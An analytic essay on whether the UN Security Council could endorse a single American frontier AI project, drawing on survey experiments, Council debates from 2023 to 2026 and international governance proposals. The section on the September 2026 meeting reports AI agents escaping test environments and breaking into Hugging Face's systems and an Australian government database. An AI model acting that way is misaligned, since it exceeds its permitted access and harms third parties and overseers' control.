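Chapman's other prediction, that approval from habitual objectors is especially persuasive, has weaker evidence behind it. In 2018, Matsumura and Tago told one group that China and Russia rarely approve such requests. Support in that group was no higher than among people who knew only that the whole Council had agreed. But both groups already knew that China and Russia had voted yes, so the experiment tested only whether a reminder of how unusual this was would increase support. Comparing a Chinese yes with a Chinese abstention would be a stronger test of the prediction.

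### The missing abstention

Mikulaschek's results are more troubling for a project that a divided Council approves. A resolution that passed over three negative votes did only about 3 points better with the public than a draft that Russia vetoed, although only the resolution would make the war lawful. If people judged AI projects this way, Northlight's sponsors would gain much more public support from removing the last objections than from getting the ninth vote.

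However, the dissenters in Mikulaschek's study voted against the resolution, whereas China would be more likely to abstain on Northlight, and neither experiment included an abstention. The nearest evidence on this comes from newspapers. Mikulaschek collected 463 English-language articles from 162 papers in 38 countries, all published on 19 March 2011, the first day of the air strikes on Libya. Of these papers, 88 per cent reported that the Council had authorised the strikes, and 44 per cent reported that the vote had not been unanimous. The vote, two days earlier, had five abstentions and none against, so these journalists considered abstentions alone a division worth mentioning.

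Readers would therefore probably hear about a Chinese abstention on Northlight, but we can only guess how they would react. The effect should fall between those of a unanimous vote and open opposition, and an abstention accompanied by a hostile speech would presumably do more damage than a quiet one. Scherzinger, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, notes that scholars commonly treat unanimous resolutions as "signals of legitimacy", which suggests that even one abstention does some damage to legitimacy.

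Unanimity also protects governments from some of the blame when things go wrong. Mikulaschek asked the people who had read the invasion story to imagine that the war had proved longer and costlier than experts expected. If the Council had been unanimous, 20 per cent blamed the American government, compared with 26 per cent if three members had voted no, 34 per cent after a Russian veto and 44 per cent if most countries had been opposed. A government worried about an accident at Northlight would therefore have a reason to seek approval that was unrelated to rivals. Other Council members might notice that they were being asked to share the blame, and hesitate.

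### Why approval changes minds

The experiments also provide evidence about the theories, because the researchers asked people what they believed about the war as well as whether they supported it. Mikulaschek found three beliefs that helped explain why a unanimous vote raised support more than a divided one: that other countries would share the burden, that the benefits to the United States would outweigh the costs, and that the intervention had a firmer legal basis. Beliefs about whether the intervention was moral or would succeed did not help explain the difference.

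In Japan, the Council's decision affected whether people thought the operation was legal, legitimate, good for the world or done for American interests. It hardly affected how costly, long or bloody they expected it to be. Matsumura and Tago take this as evidence against Thompson, who expected approval to inform publics about consequences. The criticism seems only half right, since Thompson also thought publics wanted to know whether a policy served collective or selfish interests, and the decision did affect Japanese views on that. Americans may also think more about burden-sharing because they would be paying for the war.

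Legality is a common factor in these findings. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Dutch citizens on armed intervention against mass atrocities, Council authorisation influenced support more than whether the chance of success was 80 or 20 per cent. If legality explains much of the effect in these experiments, Council approval of Northlight should move opinion less, because the project would be lawful without it. Approval might matter more if the Council had first restricted frontier AI in general, or if the project were a joint one, so that foreigners could expect to share its costs and benefits.

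The effect of Council approval also depends on how much people trust the Council. In the invasion story, people who trusted the Council's judgement completely were 45 percentage points more likely to support a war with unanimous backing than one that most countries opposed. Those who had no trust in the Council, about 13 per cent of the sample, gave much the same answers whatever it did.

### From allied publics to rival governments

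All these experiments concern war, which differs from an AI project in more than its legal status. Their scenarios had an aggressor and victims, and the Council approved a response. Northlight would not be stopping a crime, and respondents might well see the approved project itself as the danger. A war also calls for a decision within weeks, whereas an AI project could run for years after people heard about the vote.

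Respondents in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands also live in democracies in the American alliance system, and opinion about the UN varies widely even among such countries. In 2011 the Pew Research Center asked people in 23 countries whether their governments needed UN approval before using force against international threats. A majority or plurality said yes in nine countries, including Germany at 76 per cent and Spain at 74. In six the prevailing view was that approval was unnecessary, and in eight opinion was divided.

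Chinese respondents' views on military action depend partly on whether the UN has authorised it. In August and September 2013, researchers gave 5,744 people in China and 4,214 in Brazil a story about an unnamed Country B that would have a nuclear bomb within six months, and asked whether Country A should attack to prevent this. The story told some respondents that the UN had authorised the attack and others that it had not. In both countries, UN authorisation affected the answers more than whether Country B was a democracy, which made a difference of 7.7 points in Brazil and about 3 in China. The Chinese sample was mostly young, urban and well educated.

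This story is the closest to an AI race, because the attack is meant to stop a rival's programme. The result suggests that some Chinese citizens would be less willing to support an attack on Northlight if the Council had refused to authorise one, and perhaps less willing still if the Council had forbidden it. But the researchers left the countries unnamed, partly because Chinese rules forbid direct survey questions about national security policy. Suong, Desposato and Gartzke (2023), in *Thinking generically and specifically in International Relations survey experiments*, compared answers from Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine to see whether this matters. In an AI version, leaving the countries unnamed would hide little, because most people would guess that they were the United States and China.

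Public opinion would be a weak guide to Beijing's behaviour in any case. Covert sabotage appeals to governments because they do not have to explain it. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (Busby, Kafura and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on foreign policy elites, who are closer to decision-makers than the public is, but the participants were American. Thompson assumed that leaders know enough about security not to need the Council's advice on whether a policy is wise. They do lack knowledge of the other side's intentions, which surveys of the public do not measure.

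Attitudes to the UN in general are more favourable than Pew's question about force might suggest. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (2022) reports a study in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Respondents chose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed on nine features, which let researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Respondents widely supported keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members. They also wanted bodies that represent citizens more directly to control its decisions, and their preferences depended partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence. Support for a stronger UN is therefore a poor proxy for support for the Security Council, where five governments have a permanent veto.

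Polls showing support for international control of AI need similar care. Someone who wants every frontier project under international rules might be especially unlikely to accept an American project with a special endorsement. Questions about control also don't measure how people would react to a particular vote, with particular countries for and against.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could describe an inspected American AI project to people in countries such as India, Brazil, Japan and Germany, and vary only whether the Council had approved it unanimously, approved it with China abstaining, failed to approve it because of a Chinese veto, or never voted. They would need about 2,450 people per version, or nearly 10,000 per country, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a four-point difference between two versions. Other respondents could read about a Chinese project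 on which the United States had abstained, which would show whether people respond to the Council's approval or simply favour one side.

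## What governments and scholars have said about AI and the Council

Security Council speeches are a better guide than surveys to what the Council might pass on AI, because the speakers represent the governments that would vote. The Council first met formally on AI in July 2023 and has discussed it every year since. None of these meetings was about approving a particular project, so they are only indirect evidence about Northlight.

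### The early meetings, 2023 to 2025

Britain called the Council's first meeting on AI, held on 18 July 2023. China's delegate said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the American delegate warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global watchdog, as Deccan Herald's *UN officials urge regulation of artificial intelligence* reported. Brazil, then an elected member, agreed that the Council should be ready to respond to incidents involving AI, but did not want governments to treat AI mainly as a security problem by concentrating discussion in the Council.

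In 2024 the United States and China could still agree on general texts about AI. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity in July, both without a vote. In October all fifteen Security Council members accepted a presidential statement on scientific developments. Security Council Report takes this as a sign that even the permanent members thought the subject deserved more systematic attention. Switzerland and others also wanted the Secretary-General to send the Council analytical reports on new technology, but could not get agreement.

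The United States, under President Biden, chaired the next AI meeting on 19 December 2024. Britain's deputy ambassador thanked Washington for its "international leadership" in AI governance (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, and that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" (China Daily, *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide*, 2024). He was probably referring to American controls on chip exports, among other things.

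The American position had changed sharply by the open debate that South Korea convened on 24 September 2025. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, takes this to mean that the UN will not dictate American policy. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said the world urgently needed a consensus on global governance and promoted President Xi Jinping's plan for it, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

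The other speakers in 2025 mostly asked for modest measures. Slovenia wanted regular briefings from the Secretary-General, and Somalia wanted early-warning systems. Morocco suggested an approach like Resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. China asked the Council to give priority to the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. That is a much narrower request than the one Chinese officials make of the UN as a whole, which is to govern AI. Russia doubted that AI as a general theme fell within the Council's mandate.

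Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece followed the debate with a joint statement on 31 December 2025. They noted that the misuse of AI could worsen existing conflicts, and urged Council members to work together to anticipate, assess and address new risks. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* points out that the timing was deliberate, because Slovenia's two-year term was ending. The statement proposed no binding measure, and France was the only permanent member to join it. That is weak support for such a mild text, although some governments may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to its content.

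### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France held a ministerial meeting on the risks of frontier AI during its Security Council presidency in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that it was the first Council meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems.

Recent events had made the subject less speculative. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached external systems during similar tests. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that on the day of the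 meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

France argued that AI falls within the Council's purview because it gives more people access to expertise that can serve peaceful or harmful ends in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The French foreign minister, who chaired the Council's meeting on AI, said that developers should increase AI's capabilities no faster than people learn to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Xinhua report by 尚 and 谭 (2026).

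The argument about expertise is the easiest for the Council to accept, because the Council has treated the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to the peace since Resolution 1540. That argument would justify measures against people who use AI to make weapons, but it does not show that a well-guarded laboratory with no such customers threatens anyone. To approve Northlight, the Council would need to explain why the project itself, or the rivalry around it, was a matter of international peace.

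The Australian case suggests another way an AI incident could come before the Council. An American company's system had entered a foreign government's database, which could have led to a dispute between the two states, and any UN member can bring such a situation to the Council under Article 35 of the Charter. But governments have been reluctant to do this even after deliberate cyberattacks. Security Council Report found that states often write to the Council to complain of hostile cyber operations, but seldom invoke Article 39 and do not usually ask for a special meeting. In March 2020, Council members discussed a large cyberattack on Georgia in a closed session with no formal outcome. Britain, Estonia and the United States then publicly blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

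### What the witnesses asked for

Four outside speakers briefed the ministers. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told them that the dangers were "real and imminent". He identified three threats, which were catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. He said that the race between AI companies "is not a law of nature" and that they could slow down, though the companies say competition forces them to keep going. According to Stanciuc, he called for governments to license frontier AI.

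Licensing is the closest any of the four came to the idea of an approved project, but a licensing authority applies the same conditions to every applicant, whereas Northlight's sponsors want the Council to single out one project for endorsement. Bengio's concern about concentrated power also counts against giving one laboratory special protection. His *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) proposed a network of publicly accountable laboratories, partly so that no single laboratory could seize or misuse the technology.

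Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share warnings, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

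Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check each other's commitments; and common testing standards, with a system for notifying governments of serious incidents. The fourth speaker, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, wanted companies to share full records of what their agents had done. He thought the greatest danger was that only a handful of companies and countries would have powerful AI. Hugging Face's business depends on openly shared models, so he has a commercial reason to oppose closed projects, though many governments outside the United States and China would probably agree with him.

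According to the published accounts, none of the four asked the Council to approve or protect a project. Their requests still matter for Northlight because Council approval would require much of what they asked for. The table lists what the Council could do about each request and the main obstacle it would probably face.

| Request | Made by | What the Council could do | Probable obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
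| Ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | Add AI to the duties under Resolution 1540 | Agreeing how far the ban reaches into ordinary biology |
| Report serious AI incidents | All four, in different forms | Call on states to report them | Defining an incident; protecting secrets |
| Verify what frontier models can do | Amodei | Endorse or order inspections | American opposition to UN oversight |
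| License frontier developers | Bengio | Require national licences, or create a licensing body | American opposition, and the old complaint that the Council should not legislate |

Amodei's proposed ban on biological weapons work looks the most likely to pass, since no government publicly defends such weapons, but it would do the least for an AI project seeking approval. Verification would help such a project most because it would let other states see what Northlight was building, though the American government has rejected that kind of international oversight.

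### Washington and Beijing on governance by the UN

Trump addressed the General Assembly the day before the meeting. When Amodei and Altman arrived in New York, they had to contend with his description of AI oversight as a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026). Kratsios then told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to 尚 and 谭, he also said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Gold (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that contrasted even with Xi's.

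The fullest account of Fu Cong's speech for China is 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), in Chinese. Fu supported the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI and wanted developing countries to have a greater say. He called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He objected to exclusive "small circles" in technology and to forcing countries to choose sides, and said every country had the right to choose its own AI products. He also invited more governments to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which China had promoted. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) likewise describes China as open to international oversight within the UN.

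The United States would refuse a Council role, but China might not welcome one for an American project. Fu supported the UN in general and wanted developing countries to have more influence. They would have that influence in the General Assembly but would mostly lack it in the Council, where five of the fifteen members have vetoes. His objection to exclusive circles would also apply to Northlight unless engineers from China, or at least from many countries, could take part. An approval open to any inspected project would fit his speech much better than one that named Northlight alone.

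The American position would be an obstacle even before any Chinese veto. A government that applies for the Council's approval concedes that the Council's opinion on AI projects matters, and Kratsios has spent two years telling the Council that the United States doesn't want international bodies to have that influence. Northlight would probably never reach a vote unless the White House changed its mind or decided that a single endorsement was not "global governance".

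The second possibility is plausible. The same administration asked the Council to endorse its plan for Gaza in November 2025, because the endorsement was useful and required little from Washington beyond written reports. It might seek a similar text that welcomes Northlight and says little about inspection. But China would have the least reason to accept that kind of text, as in the earlier example of four drafts.

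Positions can also change with governments. The American administration that chaired the 2024 meeting was proud of its General Assembly resolution on AI, and a project lasting several years could outlive the present policy. But Northlight's rivals would also notice that American policy can change, and might doubt that the next administration would keep any promise to admit inspectors.

The other three permanent members were less sharply divided. France wanted UN rules. Britain's foreign secretary said that governments must ensure the safety of AI and the transparency of the companies that build it. Russia's deputy ambassador said that human control of AI was essential, but that each state should set its own controls and any international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Russia and the United States therefore agree that AI controls should stay national.

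### A bilateral channel and what might follow it

In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation calls the incident agreement narrow. Officials from both countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

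An incident channel would help with one of the dangers of a race. If an agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would want to know at once whether it was an attack or an accident, and a quick, credible answer could prevent retaliation. The channel would not settle which projects each side would tolerate, and a government that had ordered the intrusion could use it to lie. Its main value for Northlight would be as a test of whether the two governments are honest with each other. If they told the truth about embarrassing accidents for a few years, each would have better reason to believe the other about larger matters.

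A full bilateral deal on frontier projects might make Council approval unnecessary, or it might make approval possible. Cold War arms control offers examples of both. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles through agreements with each other, without the Council, because no other state needed to do anything. They treated the NPT differently because they wanted other countries to give up nuclear weapons. In June 1968 the Council adopted Resolution 255, which welcomed the intention of certain nuclear powers to assist any non-nuclear party to the treaty that came under nuclear attack or threat. Ten members voted for it and five abstained, including France and India.

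The closest precedent is the 2013 agreement to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, which the Council made binding within two weeks. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people that August, the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September, American and Russian negotiators in Geneva agreed on a plan to remove and destroy the weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the global ban, adopted a detailed timetable on 27 September. That night, all fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 2118, which endorsed the timetable and required Syria to cooperate.

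The Syrian case also shows how such an arrangement can fail. Resolution 2118 stated that the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply, but imposing them required another vote, which Russia could veto. Inspectors later found evidence of continued chemical attacks. In 2017 Russia blocked renewal of the mandate of the UN body that was identifying who had carried them out.

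By analogy, the United States and China would need the Council if their deal on Northlight depended on other countries. They might want every state to stop saboteurs from using its networks, or want chip-making countries to supply only inspected projects. If they only wanted a promise to leave each other's laboratories alone, a private agreement would be quicker, would not need the consent of Russia, France or Britain, and would suit Washington's dislike of global governance.

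China might be less comfortable with a deal made only with the United States. Its ambassador has told the Council that a small number of countries should not set the rules for AI, and other governments would quote him if the two countries divided frontier AI between them. Taking the deal to the Council would answer part of that complaint, although the Council has only fifteen members. China therefore has its own reason to want a resolution after a deal, even if it would never accept one as a substitute.

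### The Council's readiness

Two research groups assessed the Council's work on AI in 2026, and both recommended building on existing practices. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal. Members raised the subject irregularly, usually when a member interested in it held the presidency. In March the organisation proposed an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. Global Issues reported that a Council group of that name first met on 18 November, six days before the debate on new technology. An informal group issues no binding decisions, which presumably made it easier for reluctant members to accept.

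Security Council Report also compares the Council's work on technology with its handling of small arms. The General Assembly and its conferences wrote the general rules, and the Council applied them through embargoes and peacekeeping mandates. The Council first took up small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted its first general resolution on them in 2013. On the same timetable, starting from July 2023, a general resolution on AI would arrive in 2037, too late for a project that expected to reach its goal in two or three years.

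Some governments would prefer to keep that division of labour. In a 2024 debate on cyber threats, Switzerland said that writing rules of behaviour was a matter for the General Assembly and its expert groups, not the Council. A resolution that approved Northlight on detailed conditions would, in effect, set the first rules for frontier AI, so it would face this objection as well as those of the permanent members.

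*Aware but Unwired*, a report from the Center on International Cooperation, lists AI's unclear place under Article 39 among the Council's five practical gaps. The Charter's drafters designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors and conduct that can be attributed to them, but AI involves private companies and systems whose workings are hard to observe. The Council also lacks regular access to technical expertise. The report recommends recurring briefings, more attention to AI in the Council's work on particular conflicts, and a clearer account of when AI would count as a threat to the peace. The permanent members do not agree enough to create a new agenda item or a dedicated body, and a body to inspect Northlight would require still more agreement.

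The Article 39 question needs separate answers for different dangers. Someone might use AI to make a weapon, an AI system might escape its developers and do damage abroad, or states might attack each other's projects for fear of losing the race. France's argument is about weapons, and the incidents of 2026 are evidence that systems can escape, though so far without damage on the scale of a war. An approval of Northlight would rest mainly on the danger of conflict between states, which has the least support in what governments have told the Council. Guterres, who as Secretary-General has no vote, came closest in November, when he said that members had "a special duty to ensure that competition over emerging technologies does not destabilise" peace and security.

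### Proposals for a permitted or shared project

Scholars and companies have proposed several plans for deciding who may build the most powerful AI. The role each plan gives the Council reflects how its designers expected the great powers to behave.

The draft *International Agreement* on superintelligence, which would halt the advance of AI capabilities for everyone, creates its own executive council, also with a veto, instead of leaving approval to the Security Council. The drafters evidently expected that great powers would not join a body that could overrule them. If they are right, moving the decision out of the UN would mainly let the founders choose who has the veto, and the difficulty that Baruch faced in 1946 would remain.

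*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) comes nearest to the idea of a single permitted project. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would concentrate on safety, keep its work highly secure and share the benefits among its members. The moratorium would bind only the countries that signed, but the Council could extend it to other countries through a Chapter VII decision. That decision would need China's vote or abstention, so a consortium that excluded China could not get the extension.

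OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. It also proposed an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, to inspect systems above a certain level of capability. Altman's requests to the Council three years later were more modest, and the published accounts mention no joint project. The IAEA model implies a role for the Council, because the agency's statute requires its board to report violations to the Council. But under that model the agency checks whether a programme is within the rules, and the Council hears about breaches after they happen.

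*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a new international organisation that would certify countries, not individual projects, if their regulation met agreed standards. Member countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified places or export key components to them. Northlight would gain its standing from the quality of American regulation, as a laboratory in Shanghai could from Chinese regulation. The Council would not need to vote, because the trade restrictions would enforce the standards. The weakness is that an import ban may have little effect on a project built for military advantage, which may have no products to sell, or on the United States and China, which both have large home markets.

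*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) separates tasks that other plans combine. It describes one body to build scientific consensus, another to set standards and monitor compliance, a partnership to develop advanced AI and spread access to it, and a joint project for safety research. A project like Northlight could be the partnership, with a separate body checking its work. Outsiders would find those checks more convincing than checks by inspectors who answered to the project.

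| Proposal | Who may build frontier AI | Who decides | Possible role for the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft *International Agreement* | Nobody beyond the agreed limits | Its own executive council, with a veto | None needed for approval |
| MAGIC | One consortium | The member states | Extend the ban to non-members |
| OpenAI (2023) | Inspected companies, or a joint project | Governments and an inspection authority | Act on reported violations |
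| Trager and colleagues | Developers in certified countries | A certifying organisation | Support trade measures |
| Ho and colleagues | Various, including a partnership | Separate bodies for separate tasks | Endorse the arrangement |

None of these proposals makes the Council the body that approves a project, so the last column mostly describes what the Council could add. Baker's treaty regime also assigns approval to a treaty body. Cleobury's proposal comes closest, but the declarations the Council would endorse concern the military use of AI, not permission to build a particular system.

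Designers have good reasons to choose a body other than the Council to approve AI systems. An approving body has to test systems, reopen its decisions when the systems change, and treat similar applicants alike. The Council has no laboratory, changes a third of its members every year, and bargains over each text. It would be better suited to endorsing conditions that a technical body had written and would monitor, as it did with Syria's chemical weapons. No such body exists yet for Northlight, and the United States and China would have to agree on who staffed it before the Council had anything to endorse.
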